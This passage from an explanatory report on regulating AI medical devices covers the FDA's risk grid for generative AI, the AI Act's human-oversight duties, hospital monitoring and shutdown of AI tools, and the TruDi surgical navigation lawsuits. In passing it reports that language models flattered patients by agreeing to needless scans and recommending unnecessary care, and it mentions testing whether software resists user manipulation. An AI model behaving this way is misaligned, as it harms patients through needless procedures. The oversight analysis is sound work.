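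The EU rule in effect treats an operation as a possible harm of software, which is a sensible starting point for preventing needless operations. But it only makes the assessment stricter. The manufacturer has to demonstrate a clinical benefit, which the regulation defines as a meaningful, measurable outcome that is relevant to patients, including outcomes related to diagnosis. A manufacturer may therefore be able to meet this requirement by reporting how many cancers its software finds, including overdiagnosed ones.

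Britain still uses regulations from 2002 based on older EU law. They place much medical software in the lowest class, where manufacturers themselves declare that their products comply. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), plans to move some of this software into higher classes.

### The FDA's risk grid for generative AI

The FDA thinks generative AI may bring "unique risks" compared with traditional software and other AI devices, according to MedTech Dive. Generative products are harder to test because users can type almost anything and get different answers to similar questions. The FDA acknowledges that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample, as quoted in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

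In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on other ways to evaluate these products. The agency states on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance, does not set expectations for companies' evidence, and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority for these ideas. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

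The paper's risk grid has two axes. The first is what the software does, which has four levels: giving non-directive information, giving information that directs the user towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences would be, from limited to severe, if someone relied on a wrong output. The FDA would expect more evidence as the risk rises.

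Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA, describes some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high, even though the software only gives information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

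The table places three products on the grid. The FDA's paper is about generative AI, which may include SRT-H because its planner writes its instructions in words.

| Product | Activity | Consequences of an error | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's notes | Action-directing when it warns against a treatment, otherwise non-directive | Limited for a cold, severe for a missed case of meningitis | Ordering tests or drugs by itself |
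| A chatbot that tells patients whether they need emergency care | Action-directing | Severe, because it may wrongly reassure someone having a heart attack | Calling the ambulance or booking a scan itself |
| SRT-H, if surgeons used it on patients | Acting under supervision | Severe, because it could cut the bile duct | Operating without a surgeon who can stop it |

AI Consult shows that it is difficult to give a product a single position, because its activity and the consequences both vary from patient to patient. A company could also try to lower its product's position by softening the wording. The FDA anticipates this and, according to Innolitics, would judge the output by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. It would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can end by directing the patient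 towards an action.

The agency would count unnecessary escalation as a harm, so a chatbot that sent everyone to an emergency department would do badly. This is better than measuring only missed illness, which would give a regulator no reason to object to the unnecessary care that Gourabathina and colleagues found language models recommending.

### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

The FDA's paper divides evaluation into two stages. The first, benchmarking, tests the finished product on many prepared cases without involving patients in their care. The product has to be the version that users will get, because a company's instructions and safeguards can change how the underlying language model behaves. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might test, depending on the product. They include whether the software:

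- recognises emergencies without sending too many people for urgent care
- stays within its intended use when a user tries to manipulate it
- admits when it is uncertain
- avoids coercive language
- performs equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy
- stops for a human's approval before an irreversible action, if it carries out tasks in several steps

The graders would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the language model, even if the graders are language models themselves.

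The second stage, clinical confirmation, tests whether those results hold in patient care. The FDA describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour: running the software on past patients' data, deploying it in shadow mode, testing it in conversations with actors trained to play patients, having clinicians judge its answers on real cases, and conducting a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every product.

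When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. This comparison would protect patients against unusually bad advice but could hide overtreatment. If most clinicians order a scan that patients don't need, software that orders it too will meet the standard. A study would have to count needless tests separately to detect this.

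Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, regards the two stages as new names for verification and validation, the existing checks that a device meets its specifications and its users' needs. Lenz also points out that the FDA does not explain how a developer should write specifications for software whose output varies. Without specifications, there is no standard for deciding whether the software passes.

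Generative products can already reach the market through existing routes. The FDA cleared one, UpDoc, through the 510(k) pathway in December 2025. According to Innolitics, UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed protocol, and a clinician supervises it. That design limits how the language model can affect a patient and makes the product much easier to test.

### The dispute over the discussion paper

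The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varied. The comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) sets out several objections from business.

The Chamber accepts the grid for planning how much evidence a product needs, but opposes using it to decide the product's legal pathway. It also asks for clear criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place similar products differently on the grid. If a small difference in position brought a much heavier burden, companies might design their products to stay on the lighter side of a boundary instead of to address the risk. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how the grid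 relates to its three device classes.

The FDA suggests that software for patients may be riskier because patients cannot check its output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that the FDA should not presume this, and contrasts a tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The contrast is fair, but the first tool's output goes to a doctor before any treatment. The FDA's concern seems justified when a chatbot tells a patient directly to have a test, since few patients could tell if the test was needless.

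A third disagreement is about competence. The FDA modelled its evaluation on how doctors qualify, through examinations followed by supervised practice. The Chamber prefers to test specific tasks, because calling software "competent" could imply a general ability that it lacks. The Chamber has the better case. An examination can sample a doctor's knowledge because people who answer hard questions well can usually answer easier ones, but software may fail at tasks that look easy to a person.

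People also disagree about how much a company should prove before sale. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version on one group of patients. It would also benefit from selling the systems that companies would need. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

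The exchange makes sense for advice that patients can easily reverse, such as a repeat blood test. It is much riskier for surgery, because monitoring would reveal a pattern of needless operations only after patients had undergone them.

Earlier consultations showed similar disagreements. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that the industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. Healthcare Dive reported that in another consultation, on monitoring AI devices in use, patients asked for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and companies opposed new requirements.

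### What human control the law requires

American device law has no general rule that a human must approve an AI's output. Any such requirement usually comes from the product's intended use. If the FDA has authorised software to assist radiologists, the manufacturer cannot market it as a replacement for them. A hospital might still use it that way, because the FDA does not regulate medical practice. The decision-support exemption gives companies another reason to keep a professional in charge, since software that replaces the professional's judgement does not qualify.

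The EU has written human control into law. Its AI Act applies in addition to device law, and it treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. Under Article 14, the manufacturer has to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
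- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These articles address several of the problems with human review described earlier. For example, a radiologist who could not cancel an automatically booked biopsy would lack the authority Article 26 requires. But neither article specifies how much time reviewers should have or what share of the software's errors they should catch. A hospital that gave its reviewers one minute per patient could argue that it complied, though a regulator might reply that "support" includes enough time.

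The manufacturer of a surgical robot would have to show that a surgeon can intervene in time, not just that the robot has a stop button, because overriding the software cannot reverse a cut duct.

A 2026 amendment moved the start of the duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, giving developers more time to prepare. AI medical devices remain high-risk under the amendment.

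A separate proposal could remove most of these duties. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a wider reform of device law that would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of products, where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission could later add similar requirements through device law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before the change becomes law, so until then developers have to plan for August 2028.

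The case for the proposal is that it would spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The main loss could be Article 26, which requires hospitals to give reviewers training and authority. Device law has no comparable duty, as it mostly applies to manufacturers. If legislators adopt the proposal, they could keep the hospitals' duty without making manufacturers go through two assessments.

### Changing the product after approval

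In the United States, a company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Repeated reviews would be slow for software that improves as it learns from new data, so the company can seek permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

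The first of these plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. The changes in a plan are supposed to stay within the device's intended use. For example, a plan could cover retraining mammography software for a new scanner, but it would be a poor way to turn software that assists radiologists into software that works without them.

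The plan's details determine how far a product can drift from what the FDA reviewed. Suppose the agency authorises the screening software from the earlier example at setting A, with a specificity of 95%. The plan allows an update if, compared with the previous version, sensitivity does not fall and specificity falls by at most one percentage point. After three updates, specificity could be 92%. Among the 9,940 people without cancer, false alarms would then rise from 497 to about 795, even though every update followed the plan.

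If the plan instead compared each update with the original version, specificity could not fall below 94%, which would limit false alarms to about 596. A hospital should therefore ask which version the company uses as its baseline. It also needs to know when an update arrives, because the threshold it chose may no longer work as intended.

Generative products can change without the device company doing anything, because many use a language model that another developer may update at any time. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that changes to the instructions, safeguards or user interface can also alter the output. The FDA suggests repeating the original benchmarks after a change and asks how companies should detect updates made by other developers. A company can protect itself with a contract that fixes the model's version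 and requires notice before any update.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary file in which the language model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's training data, known failures and planned updates. Device companies could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The agency recognises that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information, so a voluntary file may achieve little unless device companies refuse to buy models without one.

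A Senate discussion draft, the PATIENT AI Act, would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. It would also specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which the federal office for health information technology oversees. The committee behind the draft is accepting comments until 1 December 2026.

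The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the American plans. A change does not trigger a new assessment under the Act if the manufacturer specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. European device law still requires the notified body to approve some significant changes, so a plan that satisfies the FDA may not be enough in Europe.

### British trials and the WHO's advice

The MHRA launched the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out how existing rules work for new AI products. Companies test their products with the regulator, the NHS and other experts, in simulated or real settings, before or alongside the normal approval process. The first group included software that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a tool that predicts which people with chronic lung disease will get worse. The tests examined problems such as invented statements in generated text, explanations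 that clinicians can't use, and failures that appear only after sale.

Taking part in the Airlock does not mean a product is approved. The scheme helps the regulator learn about these problems before it writes rules for everyone. But it covers only a few products whose makers volunteered, and a company that sells a badly tested system has little reason to apply.

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new regulatory framework. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an eye doctor and professor at the University of Birmingham. The Commission asked the public for evidence on how to modernise the rules, how to keep patients safe as AI products change, and how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals. The last question matters for human control because, if responsibility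 is not clearly divided, a manufacturer could rely on clinicians to catch errors they have no realistic chance of noticing. The Commission's recommendations will have no legal force unless ministers or the MHRA turn them into rules.

The World Health Organization's guidance is also not legally binding, but it starts from the patient's autonomy. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) calls for humans to remain in control of medical decisions and for valid informed consent. It also calls for patients and clinicians to help evaluate AI during development and use, and to help decide where human supervision is needed, which device law leaves mostly to the manufacturer.

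The WHO's 2024 guidance on large generative models also recommends stronger checks after release than the FDA's discussion paper does. It calls for compulsory audits by independent third parties when organisations use these models on a large scale, with results published for different groups of users. Independent audits would be more credible than a manufacturer's own monitoring, but they would need funding, and poorer countries may have few qualified auditors.

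### Whether this patient needs or wants the procedure

Everyone could comply with device law and the AI Act, and the 82-year-old with severe heart failure described earlier could still have a needless biopsy. The software correctly marks his tiny prostate cancer. If the product's intended use covers men with suspected prostate cancer, it covers him, and the regulator has judged that the software performs acceptably in such men as a group. Article 14 would allow the radiologist to override the mark, but the mark is accurate.

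Other rules come closer to the decision about him.

| Rule | Benefit to patients in general | This patient's need | This patient's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device authorisation | Covered, often through a proxy | Not covered | Not covered |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | Not covered | Covered only if the person overseeing the system considers it | Not covered |
| British criteria for screening programmes | Covered, including overdiagnosis | Not covered | Not covered |
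| EU and British rules on medical X-rays | Covered | Covered | Mostly left to consent law |
| Consent law | Not covered | Partly covered, because the doctor must discuss reasonable alternatives | Covered |

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on which screening programmes to offer. Its criteria require a programme's benefits to outweigh its harms, including overdiagnosis, overtreatment and false positives. This is a much broader test than whether the software finds cancer accurately. But it applies to the programme as a whole, and would not cover a man whose own doctor ordered the scan because of his symptoms.

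The X-ray rules are the best model for judging individual need. A 2013 EU directive requires a practitioner to justify each medical exposure to radiation in advance for the individual patient. Britain has similar rules, and only a registered health professional can request the exposure there. If a language model agreed to a patient's request for an unneeded CT scan, as models often did in *SycoEval-EM*, a professional would still have to decide that the benefit to that patient outweighed the radiation risk before the scan could go ahead.

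These rules don't apply to MRI scans, biopsies or most operations, although an operation can do far more harm than an X-ray. Legislators could create a similar duty for invasive procedures that follow an AI recommendation. A clinician would have to record why this patient was likely to benefit, without relying on the software's score alone. The extra work might be hard to justify for removing a small polyp but would be minor compared with a prostate operation. Clinicians could also come to treat the duty as a box to tick, so hospitals would need to check some of the recorded reasons.

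Insurers' rules on medical necessity also concern individual patients, but an insurer can gain by refusing care. The AI Act gives people some rights to know that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them and to have that decision explained. Those rights cover a separate list of uses, which includes sorting emergency patients but not ordinary scan-reading software, so a patient would have no right under the Act to be told that such software found his cancer.

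Regulators could do more through a product's intended use. They could ask the maker of prostate software to warn against using it in men who are unlikely to live long enough to benefit from treatment, or to report how many of its marks lead to treatment of low-risk cancers. They could also encourage software that takes the patient's wishes into account. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool for planning care for people with cognitive impairment uses the patient's preferences as an input, but the agency does not require other tools to do so.

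Even with all these measures, someone would still need to talk to the patient, because American doctors can legally use a device outside its intended use, and a man's preferences may change after the software has recorded them. The 82-year-old's best legal protection is still his doctor's duty to tell him that he can leave the cancer untreated.

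## Monitoring use, investigating harm and stopping a system

Regulators judge a product mostly on evidence gathered before it is sold, but the patients, scanners, staff and software can all change afterwards. A hospital can find out whether a system has begun to cause needless or unauthorised procedures only by keeping counts of what happens to its patients. It should start several months before it introduces the system so that it has earlier figures for comparison.

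### What to count

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures per 1,000 patients | Whether the system leads to more tests or operations | The rate also rises if the clinic takes sicker patients |
| Share of biopsies that find cancer (positive predictive value) | Whether more healthy people are having biopsies | Overdiagnosed cancers count as successes, and doctors can raise the share by taking biopsies only from obvious cases |
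| Operations with benign findings | The most harmful false alarms | Some benign growths need removal anyway |
| Overrides | Whether clinicians still disagree with the software | A low rate can mean that the software is right or that nobody checks it |
| Refusals | Whether doctors are offering procedures that patients don't want | A low rate can mean that patients don't know they may refuse |
| Procedures outside the scope of consent | Failures to get permission | Staff may not record them, and some are lawful emergencies |
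| Differences between patient groups | Whether one group has more needless procedures or less care | Small groups give erratic figures, and some diseases are more common in one group |

Override rates are especially easy to misread. Suppose radiologists used to dismiss 30% of the software's marks and now dismiss 10%. The software may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped checking. To find out, the hospital can ask an independent radiologist to review a random sample of accepted and dismissed marks without being told which are which.

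Procedures outside the scope of consent rarely stand out in routine data, because the bill for an unauthorised biopsy looks the same as the bill for an authorised one. To find them, someone has to compare operation notes with consent records. If staff check 50 operations and find no mismatch, the true rate of mismatches could still be nearly 6%, so the hospital needs to combine results from many months of checks.

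Equal rates can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose doctors biopsy 2% of the women in each of two groups, and 40% of the biopsies find cancer in the first group but 20% in the second. Either women in the second group are having too many biopsies, or doctors are missing cancers in the first.

Any of these measures can become a bad proxy if managers reward staff for improving it. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (2026), the surgeon Lenworth Jacobs notes that robotic systems record every movement and the length of the operation but not later complications. He warns that efficiency measures could encourage speed over safety.

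### Sixty more biopsies and three more cancers

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people in the year before it introduces an AI tool and 10,000 in the year after. To judge whether a change could be chance, it can divide the difference between the two rates by the amount that such differences usually vary:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after, p is the rate for both years combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. If the underlying rate had not changed, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time.

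| | Before | After | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 200 | 260 | 2.8 |
| Cancers found | 60 | 63 | 0.3 |
| Benign biopsies | 140 | 197 | 3.1 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 24% | −1.4 |

The rise in biopsies is unlikely to be chance, since a change that large would happen by luck about once in 200 comparisons. The rise in cancers could easily be chance. The fall in positive predictive value could be too, because its z-score depends on the 460 biopsies rather than the 20,000 people screened. A clinic that watched only the positive predictive value might therefore dismiss a real increase in needless biopsies.

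Taken at face value, the figures show that the tool led to 60 more biopsies and found three more cancers, or 19 benign biopsies for each extra cancer. That may be acceptable, since a woman who would accept a biopsy at a 2% chance of cancer is in effect willing to accept 49 benign biopsies for each cancer found. But the figures are compatible with anything from 19 fewer cancers per 10,000 people to 25 more, so the clinic can be fairly sure of the increase in biopsies but knows almost nothing about the benefit. Reliably detecting a rise from 60 to 63 cancers per 10,000 would take more than a million people in each period. The clinic would do better to rely on large trials to estimate the benefit and use its own data to monitor biopsies.

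The calculation also can't show that the tool caused the change. The clinic may have hired a more cautious radiologist or started seeing older patients in the same year. If biopsies at a similar clinic without the tool rose from 200 to 230 over the same period, the tool may account for only about 30 of the extra 60. Introducing a tool at some sites before others allows this comparison.

### Noticing drift

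Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, caused by changes in patients, equipment, practice or the software. If the software starts flagging more scans, staff can see this within a day, but biopsy results take weeks and missed cancers may take years to appear. The share of scans flagged is therefore the best early warning of drift, although a change in it doesn't prove the software has become less accurate.

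To help find the cause of a shift in scores, the hospital runs a fixed set of old scans through the software every month and after every update. If the scores for these scans change, the software has changed. If they stay the same while the scores for new patients shift, the cause is probably the patients, the scanner or the way staff take the images.

Slow drift is easy to miss in monthly figures. Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 people a month and expects 20 biopsies. A common rule raises an alarm when a month's figure is more than three standard deviations above the expected number:

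20 + 3 × √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 33.3

If the true rate rises to 26 biopsies a month, as in the example, the clinic will reach 34 in only about one month in 14, so it could go a year without an alarm.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it carries small excesses forward. The clinic picks a number halfway between the expected rate and the rate that would worry it, here 23, and updates a running total S every month:

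new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + this month's biopsies − 23)

If the clinic does 24, 27, 25, 29 and 26 biopsies in five successive months, S rises to 1, 5, 7, 13 and then 16. With an alarm that goes off above 15, the clinic would investigate after the fifth month, although no single month looked alarming. If the average stayed at 20 a month, false alarms would be many years apart. The clinic needs a separate total to detect unusually low figures, which could mean that the software has begun to miss disease.

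A system that works can appear to be getting worse. If a sepsis alert leads to prompt treatment and the patient never develops organ damage, the alert may look like a false alarm in the records. Someone has to review a sample of these cases before anyone retrains the software to stop raising such alerts.

### Retuning, restricting or switching off

Before the system goes live, the hospital should decide what would make it act, because staff who have spent months learning to use a tool may explain away a bad figure. The plan should also name the person who can stop the system at night or at a weekend. One person should be able to stop it, but restarting it should need agreement from people who have seen the evidence.

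| What the hospital finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The software flags too many people but still ranks ill people above healthy ones as well as before | Retune the threshold and test it on recent cases |
| Performance has fallen only on one scanner or in one group of patients | Restrict the system to the places and patients where it still works |
| Performance has fallen everywhere, or nobody can explain the change | Switch it off |
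| A robot moves without a command or enters a protected zone without an override | Stop using it after one event, and preserve the machine and its records |

Adjusting the threshold is quick, but it can't repair software that has become worse at telling ill people from healthy ones. A higher threshold would then reduce needless biopsies only by missing more cancers. The manufacturer is responsible for larger repairs, which an authorised change control plan may cover in the United States.

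Statistical limits don't work well for rare injuries. Suppose a hospital does 500 robotic gallbladder operations a year, with a normal bile duct injury rate of 0.3%. It would expect 1.5 injuries a year, or three if the rate doubled. But even if the rate stayed normal, chance would produce three or more injuries in about one year in five. The hospital should investigate every injury, pause use of the robot if it can't rule out a fault, and pool its figures with other hospitals.

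Stopping a system can also harm patients, because a hospital that switches off a good tool after a false alarm may miss disease that the tool would have found. If a mistake can be undone, it makes sense to restrict the system first and then investigate, but it is safer to stop the system first when a step is irreversible.

### Working without the tool

A hospital can switch off a system safely only if its staff can do the work without it. In the MASAI trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support. With the same reduction, a clinic that screens 1,000 women a week and would otherwise have each screen read twice would need 1,120 readings a week instead of 2,000. If the clinic switched off the software, it would have to find radiologists for the other 880 readings, and it may have cut or reassigned the posts that used to cover them.

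The fallback for a stopped system depends on how long patients can wait. A screening programme can borrow radiologists or postpone invitations for a few weeks. A ward that relies on sepsis alerts has to replace them within the hour, perhaps with a simple score that nurses calculate from pulse, breathing and blood pressure. Returning to an earlier version of the software is quick if the manufacturer has kept one, but the hospital should first test it on recent patients' data, since it may not work well with a new scanner.

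Staff should rehearse the fallback by working without the tool on planned days, which also helps them keep their skills. They may find that nobody remembers how to book a second reader or where the paper chart is kept.

After switching a system off, the hospital still has to find the patients it may have misdiagnosed and recheck their results, starting with anyone due for surgery. Some may have biopsies booked because the software wrongly flagged them, and others may have gone home after it wrongly cleared them. The hospital can find these patients only if it recorded which version of the software assessed each one.

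### What the accreditors recommend

In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes hospitals and technology companies. The guidance asks hospitals to test their AI tools regularly, compare outputs with known values, track relevant outcomes and build a dashboard. Tools that drive clinical decisions need more frequent checks than tools for paperwork. Contracts with vendors should specify who does the monitoring, and vendors should tell hospitals about updates that call for an extra check.

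The guidance also recommends voluntary, confidential reporting of AI-related harm and near misses to an independent organisation, which can spot patterns across hospitals without naming them. This would help detect injuries too rare for one hospital to notice in its own figures, but hospitals that don't look for problems will have few to report.

The recommendations on monitoring set no numerical limits and give no rule for switching a tool off. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that the guidance leaves many details to healthcare organisations. That is reasonable because the guidance covers everything from billing software to cancer detection, but a small hospital may have nobody who can decide how often "regularly" should be and which results should trigger an alarm.

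CHAI has since published more detailed playbooks, which more than 100 healthcare organisations helped to develop, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate that covers a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring and training, but does not validate individual AI products.

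There is little evidence that hospitals are taking up the Joint Commission's certificate. In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first to earn it. The network says it monitors its AI tools for safety, performance and bias. According to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), it also traces every tool as inspectors would in a hospital survey. These are the network's own descriptions, and they don't show whether its patients have fewer needless procedures.

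*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) used 2023 survey data and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. The survey predates the guidance, and a hospital that checked a model once may not have monitored it since.

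### The TruDi cases

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery, which takes place close to the brain and the arteries that supply it. The system combines instrument tracking with the patient's scan. The surgeon makes every movement. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

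Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted the reports the FDA had received about TruDi. In the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

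Two patients had strokes and later sued. Erin Ralph had a balloon procedure to widen her sinus opening in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi misdirected her surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery caused a clot and a stroke. Doctors removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Dean performed a similar operation on Donna Fernihough in May 2023, and she alleges that her carotid artery burst.

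Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI partly as a marketing tool, that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems, and that the company accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these allegations. By 2024, Acclarent had paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment.

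Acclarent denies the allegations and says in court filings that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any of the injuries. In its view, the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

Ralph tried to question Acclarent before suing it. She said she didn't know whether to blame the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves or the navigation system. According to her lawyer, Dean's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", while the nerve-monitoring company's representative indicated that its equipment had seemed to work properly. The trial judge ordered Acclarent to answer questions and hand over documents. In June 2024 an appeals court reversed the order in *In Re Acclarent,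 Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), because Ralph had not shown that the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden. The court did not consider whether the AI was at fault.

Arguments over documents have continued. In February 2026 a federal judge in Fort Worth urged both sides in a suit over AI-guided surgical tools to settle an evidence dispute themselves, according to Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026). In September another Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent about redacted parts of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* (2026). The newspaper stresses that this ruling was not a finding against the company either.

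### What adverse-event reports can show

There were eight reports about TruDi in about three years before the change and 100 in about four years after it, so the yearly number rose roughly ninefold. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period, so we can't tell whether the rate per operation rose. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after the change, that rate would be the same. New features can increase sales, and publicity about injuries can prompt staff to report problems they would once have ignored. Many injuries are never reported, so the true rate could be higher in both periods.

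The reports also contain little information about causes. The FDA warns that they often lack detail, that several can describe the same event, and that they aren't enough on their own to assign blame. Even when a report mentions the AI, its account of the AI's role can be wrong. In at least 16 reports, people claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its device had missed only one, and that some of the other incidents involved the display of data. The company would not fully explain each incident, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

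Repeating the same account can make weak evidence look stronger. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* describes Ralph's case but relies on Reuters' account, so it is not a second piece of evidence.

An unusual cluster of reports is still a good reason to investigate. A hospital that used TruDi could ask the manufacturer how many operations surgeons had done with each version. It could also have its surgeons check the registration against a known landmark before approaching the artery. Both steps require little effort, and the hospital can take them before establishing whether the AI caused the problems.

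When a device may have caused or contributed to a death, American hospitals must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers must pass these reports on to the FDA, and must also report malfunctions that could cause serious harm if they happened again. But these reports, like recalls, will probably miss unnecessary operations on harmless cancers that an AI correctly detected. Reuters found 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's AI list between 2021 and October 2025, but that number is almost no use for measuring overdiagnosis.

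The FDA may also be slow to notice a pattern. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left during the cuts of early 2025. The health department says the agency applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

### Records an investigator needs

In a case like Ralph's, poor registration or tracking could make the screen show the instrument in the wrong place. The position could also be right while the AI's anatomical label or suggested path is wrong. Or the display could be correct, and the surgeon may have misread it or moved too far. An investigator needs detailed records to tell these causes apart.

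| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Which software was running? | Version, settings, action threshold and date of the last update |
| What data did it use? | The original scan, the tracking signals and the registration result |
| What did the surgeon see? | A recording of the screen, including warnings |
| Where was the instrument? | Video from inside the body, and the robot's own position data if there was a robot |
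| Who was in control? | Every command, override, pause and takeover |
| What had the patient agreed to? | The consent record as it stood before the operation |
| What happened afterwards? | Complications, repeat operations and pathology results |

An investigator who has the original data can replay the operation with the AI functions turned off or with the earlier version of the software. If the instrument still appears in the wrong place, the AI probably did not cause that error, but if it now appears in the right place, the AI is the most likely cause. The replay leaves much less to dispute, although it can't prove what the surgeon would have done with a correct display.

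The machines' clocks have to agree. If an instrument moves at 5 mm a second and the video is two seconds out of step with the tracking data, an investigator could misjudge the instrument's position by 10 mm, an error large enough to make them blame the wrong component.

Staff should copy the records before anyone updates or repairs the system, because an update can erase the version that was running. *Asharq Al-Awsat* recommends purchase contracts that require the company to cooperate with investigations and provide the necessary records. The hospital should also keep its own copy, since a company facing a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer evidence.

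The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short. Two years after her operation in June 2022, Ralph was still trying to find out what had happened, and her time to sue was about to run out. It would be safer to keep the records of any injury until the last deadline for a claim has passed. Storing full video of every operation would be expensive and would put patients' privacy at risk, so a hospital could delete routine video sooner and keep the much smaller logs.

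### Who is liable

Jacobs asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer should be responsible for harm from AI, and argues for settling this before anyone is injured. More than one of them can be liable for the same injury.

| | Usual basis of a claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The product was defective or lacked adequate warnings | Navigation software shows an instrument in the wrong place |
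| Hospital | It was careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the system, or its employee was negligent | Managers keep using a system after it crosses their own safety limit |
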